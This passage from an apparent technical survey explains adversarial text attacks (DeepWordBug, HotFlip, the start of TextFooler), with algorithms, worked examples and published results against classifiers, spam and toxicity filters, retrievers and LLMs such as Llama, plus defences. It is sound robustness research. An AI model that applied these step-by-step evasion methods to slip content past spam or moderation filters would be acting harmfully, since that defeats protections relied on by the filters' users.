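Samanta and Mehta wanted their edits to preserve meaning and grammar, but their published examples often preserve neither. In a positive review of a vampire film, the attack changes "winner" to "whiner" in "this one is a real winner". The replacement is a real word with the right part of speech, but it turns praise into an insult. The attack also deletes "interesting" from the same review, leaving "made for an 2 hours". Under the published rules, it should not have deleted that word, because "interesting" is an adjective.

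In a negative review, the attack changes "plotless comedy" to "plotless funny", which puts what looks like an adjective where the sentence needs a noun. "Funny" may have entered the pool as a synonym and so was not checked for part of speech, or the software may have mislabelled it. The attack also inserts "greatly" before "meaningful".

Both reviews probably still qualify as adversarial examples, because enough of the original opinion survives. The first still recommends the film to vampire lovers, and the second still complains that the film has no dramatic centre. In a shorter text, "whiner" could easily change the correct answer. For the tweets, however, the correct answer is a fact about the tweet's author, so no edit can change it, even one that destroys the tweet's meaning.

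One of the paper's introductory examples doesn't fit the definition. Samanta and Mehta suggest that adding "extremely" to "The movie was fair" makes the sentence negative and fools a classifier that ignores "extremely". In that case, the edit changes the correct answer but not the prediction.

Soll and colleagues' version did similar damage even though it checked every candidate's part of speech, because a word with a matching part of speech may still not fit the sentence. It changed "a completely different movie" to "a trivia movie", and "The title screen is all in spanish" to "The title screen excels all in spanish".

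Samanta and Mehta did not ask readers to judge the altered texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to judge texts altered by nine later attacks that change words. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of altered ones, so the edits account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. The benchmark *TCAB* (2022) includes a case much like "whiner", in which a later attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Attacks such as TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and BERT-Attack added automatic checks on meaning.

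### Counting changes when words come and go

Gao and colleagues' table gives the distance for this attack as the number of words modified, or L0. This works for replacements, such as changing "a real winner" to "a real whiner", where both texts have three words and differ at one position. But L0 compares sequences of the same length, and inserting or deleting a word changes the length. The difference x′ − x is then undefined, because the last word of the longer text has no counterpart in the shorter one.

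Padding the shorter text with a blank makes it possible to count the positions where the two texts differ, but the count is useless because a deletion shifts everything after it. In the vampire review, the attack replaces "winner" and "vicious" and deletes "interesting". The deletion shifts every later word, just as deleting the "e" from "heart" to make "hart" shifts the later letters.

| Measure | Vampire review |
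|---|---|
| Positions that differ, after padding | 32 |
| Word counts that differ | 5 |
| Word-level edit distance | 3 |

The deletion alone accounts for 31 of the 32 mismatches. If the attack had deleted the last word of the review instead, that deletion would have produced only one mismatch.

Samanta and Mehta describe inputs made of word counts, and comparing these counts avoids the problem of length. But replacing a word changes two counts, deleting a word changes one, and rearranging the whole review would change none.

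Word-level edit distance, which is Levenshtein distance computed over words instead of characters, is the natural measure. Huang and colleagues use it to prove that a classifier's output cannot change within a given number of edits. They point out that a guarantee covering only substitutions no longer applies if even one word is inserted.

The choice of measure also affects how many texts an attacker can produce within a given number of changes. On a dataset of unreliable news, Huang and colleagues' method and an earlier one limited to substitutions both had a median guarantee of 6 changes. The guarantees covered a median of about 10^34.5 texts for substitutions alone and at least 10^37.9 for all three kinds of edit, more than a thousand times as many.

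## DeepWordBug, 2018: scoring words by queries and misspelling them

The attacks by Papernot and colleagues and by Samanta and Mehta need the target model's gradients, which outsiders can rarely obtain. Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug for services such as Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. Anyone can send it a text and read the score, but the model stays on Google's servers. DeepWordBug first ranks the words by their effect on the score, then misspells the highest-ranked ones.

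### Four ways to rank words

Let F be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the original text, x₁ … xₙ. The replace-1 score measures how far this probability falls when an unknown word takes the place of word i:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

This resembles Samanta and Mehta's deletion score, except that the text keeps its length. The temporal head score looks only at the text up to word i, and the temporal tail score only at the text from word i onwards:

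THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The combined score is THS(xᵢ) + λ · TTS(xᵢ), where λ is a weight that the attacker sets in advance.

Suppose a classifier gives "hardly a dull moment" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. The attacker sends in altered and shortened versions and gets back these probabilities:

| Word | Word made unknown | Text up to this word | Text from this word on |
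|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| a | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| dull | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| moment | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Subtraction gives the scores, here with λ = 1:

| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal head | Temporal tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| moment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

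The temporal head score ranks "hardly" last because the word affects the meaning of the words after it. The other three scores rank it first. If the attacker can misspell only one word, "hardly" is the right choice, since removing it lowers the probability to 0.20 and changes the prediction. Misspelling "dull", which the temporal head score ranks first, leaves the prediction positive at 0.60.

All four rules need numerical scores, so DeepWordBug doesn't work with label-only access. Replace-1 takes n + 1 queries for a text of n words, the temporal scores each take about as many, and the combined score takes about twice as many. Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can produce all the temporal head scores in a single pass, but an attacker who sees only the final output has to send each opening of the text separately. The single-pass method would not work on their own word-level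 target even with full access, because that network also processes the text backwards from the last word, so each opening needs a new pass.

### Spending the budget on misspellings

The attacker then changes letters in the chosen words. Gao and colleagues propose four kinds of edit:

| Edit | "Computer" becomes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Comptuer | 2 |
| Substitute a random letter | Computnr | 1 |
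| Delete a random letter | Compter | 1 |
| Insert a random letter | Comnputer | 1 |

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Score every word in the text.
2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Misspell the next word on the list and add the edit distance to a running total.
4. Repeat step 3 until the total reaches the budget, then return the text.

DeepWordBug never checks whether the prediction has changed. The attacks by Papernot and colleagues and by Samanta and Mehta stop as soon as it does, but DeepWordBug uses its whole edit budget even when one edit would be enough. Its results therefore show how much accuracy a model loses at a given budget, but not how few edits an attacker needs. The attack also scores the words only once, so it misses changes in a word's importance after edits to neighbouring words that the model no longer recognises. The published loop doesn't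 specify what to do if every word has been edited and some of the budget remains.

### Why one wrong letter was enough

The main target was a word-level LSTM that mapped every word outside its dictionary to a single "unknown" entry, so one wrong letter usually turned a known word into "unknown".

The type of edit made little difference in Gao and colleagues' tests because all four edits usually produce the same unknown token. Swapping did worse only because it uses up the edit budget twice as fast. Changing the dictionary size between 5,000 and 20,000 words also made little difference.

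Gao and colleagues expect few misspellings to match another real word, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary seldom holds more than 50,000 words. But this calculation treats misspellings as random strings, when they differ from real words by only a small edit. For example, deleting one letter turns "heart" into "heat". A match is also more likely for short words, which have fewer possible spellings.

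The unknown token can itself favour one class. In the Enron collection of legitimate emails and spam, 70% of unknown words occurred in spam, so misspelling a word also pushed an email towards the "spam" class. Gao and colleagues found that the attack was better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which is what a spammer wants. But it sometimes worked on spam too. Changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" lowered one message's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

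Gao and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network that reads individual characters, replacing important characters with spaces, as in "co ld" for "could". This network has no unknown words, so the damage must come from breaking up letter patterns it had learned.

### Results at a budget of 30 edits

The main experiment covered eight datasets, including news articles, encyclopedia entries, product reviews and the Enron emails. Gao and colleagues compared their four scores with random selection and with ranking words by the size of the gradient. On the word-level model, every method used letter substitution with a budget of 30. The table shows the average share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

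| Selection rule | Word-level LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Gradient | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Temporal head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Temporal tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |

The gradient results for the word-level model contain an error. On AG's News, a collection of news items in four classes, the paper reports that the attack lowers accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%. That is a relative loss of 46.4%, but the paper lists 10.13%. The next dataset in the column has the same 10.13%, so this is probably a copying mistake. Correcting it raises the gradient average to about 21%. If the 48.5% is wrong instead, the published average is right. In either case, the temporal tail score does much better than the gradient.

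It is less clear why the gradient did so badly. Gao and colleagues conclude that it "is not a good measurement of token importance", but they tested only its size. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a word's vector, whereas a misspelling replaces the vector with the one for "unknown". The gradient's size also doesn't show whether that change would raise or lower the score. An attacker with white-box access could instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of the actual replacement, as HotFlip does for character swaps. The replace-1 score measures that effect directly.

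On the character model, the temporal head score was hardly better than random selection. Replace-1 was the best rule on average but not on every dataset. On the Enron emails, it reduced the character model's accuracy by 20.13%, while the gradient rule reduced it by 27.84%. Random selection beat the gradient rule in one case, cutting the word-level model's accuracy on Enron from 96.4% to 67.8%, compared with 76.7% for the gradient rule. The link between unknown words and spam may explain this, since misspelling almost any word in a legitimate email would push the model's prediction towards "spam".

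The two baselines also misspell the words they select, so the experiment supports only the claim that scores from queries pick better words to misspell than these baselines do. It doesn't show that DeepWordBug beats the full attacks of Papernot and colleagues or of Samanta and Mehta.

### How much text 30 edits can change

Gao and colleagues describe the edits as small, but how small they are depends on the length of the text. Thirty one-letter substitutions affect about 16% of the words in the average Enron email, which has 190 words, and about 74% of those in the average AG's News item, which has 40.6. The results for the two datasets therefore reflect very different amounts of damage, although ε is 30 in both. Gao and colleagues also tested smaller values of ε and report that the model misclassified many texts after only 5 edits.

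They argue that people can still read the altered texts, and cite a psychological study in which swapping letters slowed readers by only about 11%. But their main results used random substitutions, which remove the original letter. They report no test with readers and acknowledge that readability is subjective. One of their examples, an email about gas pipelines, contains the words "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". A reader who knows the gas business might recognize "Carthage", but others might not.

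The original comparison table lists DeepWordBug's modification as "swapping two characters", which is one of its four edits but not the one used for the main results. This matters when comparing budgets because a swap counts as two edits, so 30 edits allow 30 words with a substituted letter but only 15 with a swap.

### Transfer to other models

To test whether adversarial texts transfer between models, Gao and colleagues trained one-directional and bidirectional LSTMs, some starting with random embeddings and others with pretrained GloVe embeddings. They made adversarial texts using one model and tested the others on them. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

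This suggests that the models rely on many of the same words. The test is fairly easy, though, because all the models take whole words as input and have an unknown token. A misspelling that turns a word into the unknown token for one model will usually do so for the others, so whether the attack transfers depends on whether the word matters to them too.

On the Enron emails, the model gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the successful adversarial texts, so a filter that rejected uncertain predictions would have missed most of them.

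### Correcting the spelling

An obvious defense against misspelled words is a spelling corrector. Gao and colleagues ran texts they had already altered through a standard corrector, then fed the output to a word-level LSTM whose original accuracy was 88.45%.

| Edit to each selected word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% |
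| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% |

The corrector undid most of the damage from a single swap or insertion. Deletions were harder to repair, probably because a missing letter leaves several plausible corrections. After two deletions, accuracy recovered only to 33.67%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Human readers would also find those words harder to recognize, so some of the texts may no longer be fair adversarial examples.

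In this test, the attacker did not know about the corrector. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can query the classifier and its defence together. Its attack, Charmer, tests every position in a text, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there. It picks the 20 positions with the most effect, tries every available character at each, and keeps the most damaging edit. Then it ranks the positions again and repeats the process.

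Charmer succeeded on 100% of the texts when attacking a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, with either of two defences in place. One defence was a trained typo corrector. The other, robust encoding, groups similarly spelled words and gives the classifier only the group.

Earlier tests of these defences barred the attacker from altering a word's first or last letter, editing a word twice, changing words of fewer than four letters, or using anything but lowercase English letters. With all these restrictions, Charmer's success rate fell to 70.34% against the corrector and 0.96% against robust encoding. Lifting only the lowercase restriction raised the rate against robust encoding to 98.09%. A spelling defence can therefore look almost perfect when tested only on the misspellings it was built to handle.

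### Training on misspelled texts

Gao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. After ten rounds of training on a set that included 20,000 altered texts, the model's accuracy on adversarial examples rose from about 12% to 62%, and its accuracy on normal texts fell slightly. Like Samanta and Mehta, they don't describe a new attack designed against the retrained model, so the 62% may overstate how well it resists attack.

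When Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained BERT on Charmer's edits, the success rate of one-character attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, and accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. Retraining gave no protection against attacks that replace whole words, which still succeeded about 95% of the time.

### Models that read word pieces

Most current language models avoid the weakness that DeepWordBug first exploited, because they split an unfamiliar word into several familiar pieces instead of treating it as one unknown token. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets and counted the resulting tokens for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. None of the models produced an unknown token, but the altered words took 3.4 to 4.1 times as many tokens as the originals.

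The fragments preserve some information, but they can also mislead the model. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", normally a single token, which becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types an extra "s". *TokSuite* (2025) compared different ways of dividing text and found that typos harmed models more when their tokens tended to be whole words, which change more than smaller pieces do when one letter is wrong.

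DeepWordBug still works on such models, though less reliably. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that it fooled BERT on 60.51% of AG's News items and RoBERTa on 56.81%. Against Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, it succeeded on 50.82% of film-review sentences. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.47% of those sentences, with an average of 2.55 character edits instead of DeepWordBug's 5.24. DeepWordBug's random choice of letters therefore seems to account for much of its weakness on these models. With word pieces, each misspelling can have a different effect, so the choice of letter can matter, whereas it made no difference when any misspelling produced the same unknown token.

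In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They compared it with BAE, which replaces whole words with suggestions from BERT. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Original questions | After DeepWordBug | After BAE |
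|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that current models are less affected by misspellings than by word replacements. Their results mostly support this, but replacing a word can also change a question's meaning, in which case a different answer isn't necessarily an error. In another of their tables, Qwen2-7B still scores 0.74 after DeepWordBug. The figures in that row match those for questions altered to fool Llama, so the row may be a copying mistake.

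The altered questions transferred poorly. Those that lowered Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.61 left Qwen2 at 0.74 and Mistral at 0.58. A shared unknown token helped attacks transfer between the LSTMs, but models with different tokenizers may split the same misspelling into different pieces, which would remove that advantage.

Typos can lower a model's score even when they aren't chosen to fool that model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos in 5% of the words in MMLU prompts lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 66.7% to 51.01% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.10% to 74.85%. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.78%. Llama's loss is about twice what Dubrovsky and colleagues found with a targeted attack, so details such as which parts of the prompt contain typos probably matter a great deal.

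Other tests found much smaller effects. In *LiteToken*, an error affecting a single token lowered question-answering performance by 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for the larger Qwen-3-32B. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a spam filter based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on messages with changes such as "netw0rk cust0mer", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. The filter caught every spam message they tried. But they used only a few messages and fixed the edits in advance, so an attacker who searched for the best edits might have succeeded.

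Larger models are not reliably safer. *LANTERN* (2026) found that they had at most a slight advantage on minor character noise, and the results varied with the model and dataset. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested realistic keyboard errors in several languages, and both small and large models lost accuracy noticeably. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. Random letter edits also changed models' predictions in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025).

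In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), researchers disguised characters in fraudulent text messages. Detectors built with older, classical methods nearly collapsed, while those based on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current chat models, held up much better. Changing the structure of the messages harmed the transformers more than heavily disguising characters did.

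Some apparent successes against current models may not be genuine. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included DeepWordBug and Charmer in a set of attacks on decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of free text. At least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of examples for Jev, the model used to construct the attacks. The rate fell to 36.6% when a success counted only if two other language models could still find the correct answer in the altered text.

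That figure also covers attacks that replace words or rewrite sentences, which are more likely to change the meaning, so the drop for misspellings alone may be different. The check can also wrongly reject a text that a human reader would have understood, because a misspelling that fools the target may fool one of the checking models as well.

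## HotFlip, 2017: estimating every character swap from one gradient

DeepWordBug uses queries to find the important words but misspells them at random. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can choose the letter as well as the word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compare every possible letter change using a single gradient.

Their attack fills a gap in the table by Gao and colleagues, where the only attack that edits characters is also the only black-box one. HotFlip's row would read:

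| Attack | Adversary | Distance | Space | Modification | Word selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | White-box | Characters changed (L0) | Input space | Changing, inserting or deleting a character | Largest estimated rise in the loss |

### Scoring a flip

The main target is a model that reads characters, so the text becomes a series of one-hot vectors, one per character. Ebrahimi and colleagues call changing one character into another a flip. Flipping a to b adds a vector v with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else in the text. On a straight-line approximation, the loss J changes by

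∇J · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾,

where both slopes belong to the position of the flip. A one-hot vector has a coordinate for every letter of the alphabet, so the gradient includes slopes for letters that do not appear in the text. This is what lets the attacker assess a replacement without trying it.

Suppose the text is "bad", the alphabet has only four letters, and the gradient has these entries:

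| Position | a | b | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now b) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 (now a) | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 (now d) | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The score of a flip is the entry for the new letter minus the entry for the current one. Changing the final d to t scores 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9, the highest of the nine possible flips. The largest single entry is 0.8, for a in the first position, but changing b to a there scores only 0.1 because the entry for b is 0.7.

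The highest-scoring flip produces "bat", a real word. In their character-level experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was outside the vocabulary, because a real word is more likely to change the meaning. Under that rule, the attacker would choose "btd", which scores 0.7.

Gao and colleagues write down a similar approximation when they introduce their replace-1 score, but their gradient baseline leaves out the replacement.

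### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

The model gives each word a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with blanks. Inserting or deleting a letter moves the letters after it, so the attacker can treat either edit as several flips at once. Inserting a t to turn "bad" into "batd" flips the third slot from d to t and the fourth from blank to d. Deleting the a to make "bd" flips the second slot from a to d and the third from d to blank. The attacker scores the edit by adding up the scores of its flips.

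Longer chains have more terms, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of shorter chains. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each total by the length of the chain's vector. For a chain of N flips, the vector has N entries of −1 and N of +1, so its length is √(2N). In the example, suppose the slope for a blank in the third slot is 0.1. The deletion then scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, more than the 0.7 for the single flip to "btd". After division, the deletion scores 0.9/√4 = 0.45 and the flip scores 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49, so the flip ranks higher.

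Ebrahimi and colleagues say that r steps of their search keep the text within an L0 distance of r. This is true of flips, but one insertion can change every character slot from that point to the end of the word. Later words don't change because each word has its own slots.

### A gradient in embedding space, candidates in input space

Most text models convert each one-hot vector into an embedding before doing anything else. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per token. Multiplying a one-hot vector x by this matrix picks out one row, e = Eᵀx. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, the chain rule gives

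∂J/∂x = E g.

The one-hot gradient is therefore the embedding matrix times the embedding gradient. Its entry for token b is the dot product of b's embedding with g, meaning that one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The score of a flip becomes

E_b · g − E_a · g = (E_b − E_a) · g.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives HotFlip's rule in this form. E_a · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary there with one multiplication by the embedding matrix (*CamoDocs*, 2026).

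The dot product also distinguishes between candidates that tie under Papernot and colleagues' sign matching. In the earlier three-coordinate example, it ranks candidate A above the candidate whose embedding barely differs from the original.

HotFlip's gradient can come from embedding space even though every candidate is a real text. The same is true of Papernot and colleagues' published algorithm, which compares only dictionary words. The "space" column in Gao and colleagues' table would be clearer if it named the space that contains the candidates. Both attacks would then be listed under input space, and "embedding space" would describe attacks that first move a vector to a point between tokens and then project it onto a real token.

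### Beam search and its cost

One edit is often not enough, and the effect of a second edit depends on the first. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising texts at each step:

1. Compute the gradient for each text in the beam.
2. Score every allowed edit to each text, and add that score to the total for the edits already made.
3. Keep the b texts with the highest totals.
4. Stop when a text fools the model or has had r edits. Otherwise, return to step 1.

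Each gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. For a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| characters, the computation required grows as follows. The figures are for L = 44, |V| = 80, r = 3 and b = 10.

- Testing every combination of r changes takes C(L, r) · |V|^r forward passes, where C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions. This comes to about 6.8 billion.
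- Beam search that tests every single change takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes, or about 106,000.
- HotFlip takes on the order of br passes in each direction, or about 30 forward and 30 backward.

The number of passes HotFlip makes does not depend on the size of the alphabet. This matters even more for word-level models, whose vocabularies contain thousands of words.

Ebrahimi and colleagues timed HotFlip against a beam search that computed the actual loss for every change. They used 100 texts averaging 44 characters, with a beam size of 10 for HotFlip and 5 for the exact search. Both methods fooled the model on every text.

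| Changes made | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search: share of texts | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Exact search: time in seconds | 10.3 | 70.2 | 705 |
| HotFlip: share of texts | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| HotFlip: time in seconds | 0.11 | 0.93 | 2.7 |

HotFlip needed about one more change on average but was roughly 75 to 260 times faster, depending on the column. These ratios are approximate because the texts in each column differed between the two methods.

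HotFlip also starts from scratch on every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this among the attack's main drawbacks, along with an amount of computation that depends heavily on the search procedure. It describes training a separate model on HotFlip's output to produce edits without access to the target model's gradients.

### When the estimate misleads

A flip changes one coordinate from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which can be too large a change for a straight-line approximation to be accurate. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, such as zero. If such a unit's input is −0.2, its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect that a flip could raise the input to 0.8 and switch the unit on.

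This weakness showed in the timing experiment, where the exact search found a single change that worked for 59 of the 100 texts and HotFlip found one for only 34. So for at least 25 texts, an effective flip existed but the gradient did not rank it high enough.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, measured the gap more fully. They attacked a character-level classifier trained on AG's News, limiting the edits to the first 30 or 35 characters so that they could test every permitted combination. In each test, the attacker could replace up to two characters with their neighbours on the keyboard and make up to two edits of one other kind. The classifier's accuracy before the attack was 87.5%.

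| Other kind of edit | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring letters | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Deleting a letter | 79.0% | 62.5% |
| Inserting a letter | 79.1% | 59.0% |

Of the texts that some combination of permitted edits could have broken, HotFlip fooled the model on about 58% when the other edit was a swap, but on only 34% when it was a deletion and 29% when it was an insertion. The effects of insertions and deletions may be harder to estimate because these edits move many letters at once. Part of the gap may come from beam search, which can discard a text that would have succeeded after more edits. A model that looks fairly robust to HotFlip can therefore still be vulnerable to edits that HotFlip missed.

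Researchers have since used the same kind of estimate for many other purposes, such as attacking search engines, testing the reward models that score chatbots' answers, and searching for prompts that change a language model's behaviour (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*). Some have also tested how well the gradient ranks replacements.

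Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, studied dense retrievers, search systems that compare queries and passages as vectors. The gradient ranked the best replacement token first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. This suggests using the gradient to shortlist replacements and then running the model on each resulting text. Tamber and colleagues do this in their attacks, scoring up to 256 candidates with the model at each step. They also found that models can look more robust than they are when the search is too small.

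Su and colleagues started from a version of HotFlip that picks a position at random and shortlists replacements only there. They changed it to shortlist replacements at every position, which raised its success rate against one retriever by 15.24% and 17.44% on two sets of questions. Part of this change restores a feature of the original attack, since Ebrahimi and colleagues' formula already compares all positions.

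The estimate can be even weaker in large language models. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, and it found that helpful replacements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking. The ranking still carried some information, because among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those ranked higher helped more often.

### Results on news articles

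Ebrahimi and colleagues' main experiment also used AG's News. The classifier built a representation of each word from its characters and passed the sequence of representations to an LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in a text, with at most one change per word, and used beam search with a beam width of 10.

HotFlip counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least a set confidence. With that threshold at 0.9, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. It changed an average of 4.1% of the characters at a threshold of 0.5, and 5.28% at 0.9. About 30% of the altered texts had only one or two changes. In one of them, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story about the township of Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

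The same number of random character changes succeeded on only 2.7% of texts at the 0.5 level. Beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient reached 6.2%. The gradient therefore accounts for most of the attack's success. A greedy search, which keeps one text at each step, did worse than the full beam, especially when the attack had to produce confident errors.

Changing 4.1% of the characters is more noticeable than it may seem. AG's News items average about 40 words, so if a word and the space after it take up about six characters, 4.1% is around ten characters. With at most one change per word, about a quarter of the words would contain an error. DeepWordBug's budget of 30 edits allowed errors in about three quarters of the words, but this does not show that HotFlip is more efficient, because DeepWordBug's main target took whole words as input.

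In the character-level model, a misspelling could make one word look like another, rather than turning it into a single "unknown" entry. After the attacker changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the model's representation were "moral" and "coral". Changing "Alps" to "llps" brought it close to "lips" and "laps", and removing the first letter of "lowered" brought it close to "powered". On average, a change chosen by HotFlip moved a word's representation much further than a random one did, so the choice of letter matters here, although it made almost no difference to DeepWordBug's word-level target.

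Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked systems that translate between German and English. They measured success by how much the changes lowered the translation's BLEU score, which compares a translation with human reference versions. The attacks changed fewer than 3% of the characters on average, and 60% of the successful ones needed only one change. Adding a letter to the German word "mein" (my) to make "meiLn" changed the English translation from "fight for my country" to "fight for Chile". Random changes did much more damage to translation than to classification, so using the gradient helped less there.

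Attacks on the news classifier mostly used flips. Attacks on German-to-English translation used insertions most often and almost never used deletions.

### Can people still read the altered text?

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the edits had changed the correct answer by asking at least three crowd workers to classify each of 600 news items. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly in their original form, but it mislabelled the 300 that HotFlip then altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

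At least one worker chose the correct class for 98.3% of the original texts and 98% of the altered ones. But the share of texts that all three workers labelled correctly was 7.95 percentage points lower for the altered texts. If three workers made errors independently at the median rates, the gap would be about 4 points, so the median may understate how much harder the texts became.

These results support the claim that most of the altered texts are real adversarial examples. However, they cover only news topics, and many words in a news item help identify its topic. A misspelling in a short film review could do more harm if it hides the one word that expresses the opinion. The workers also named the topic but did not judge whether the text looked suspicious, so the test does not show that people would miss the edits.

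### Replacing whole words

HotFlip's formula also works for words, with one coordinate for each word in the dictionary. But the replacement that raises the loss most may change the sentence's meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a sentiment classifier's answer, so the result is not an adversarial example.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added several constraints. The original word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. The attacker could not replace stop words, such as "the" and "of", or substitute another form of the same word. Ordinary embeddings gave "good" and "bad" a high similarity because they occur in similar contexts, so the researchers used embeddings they had trained further on the sentiment data.

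With these constraints, HotFlip could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, about 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, changing "clever" to "deft" moved the prediction from negative (83%) to positive (65%). Five crowd workers compared each altered sentence with its original. At least four of the five agreed that the sentiment had not changed for 32 of the 41 sentences. Fewer agreed for the other nine, so even strict constraints did not guarantee the same meaning.

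Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, reversed the method to produce the opposite error, in which a sentence's meaning changes but the model's answer does not. They replaced an important word with a dissimilar one while keeping the predicted change in the loss as small as possible. They then used the resulting sentences to train dialogue systems to recognise unsupported requests.

Both the constraints and the gradient estimate limited the word-level attack. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker replace one word with a readable misspelling outside the same classifier's vocabulary, the success rate rose from about 2% to 22.1%. That attack needs no word-similarity test, because a reader can usually recover the original word from its misspelling.

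## TextFooler and BERT-Attack: replacing words under constraints on meaning

HotFlip's constraints on meaning were so strict that it found working word replacements for only about 2% of sentences. The later attacks TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words under looser constraints and succeed on most texts. They need only score access to the target model. Both rely on automatic tests to keep the meaning intact, and researchers disagree about how well those tests work.

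### How TextFooler chooses and replaces words

Di Jin, Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in 2019 in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attack first ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct class, as Samanta and Mehta had done. If the deletion changes the predicted class, the attack adds the rise in the new class's probability to the word's score. This addition can change the ranking only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the rise equals the fall, so it only doubles the scores of words that already rank highest.

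To find replacements, the attack compares word embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

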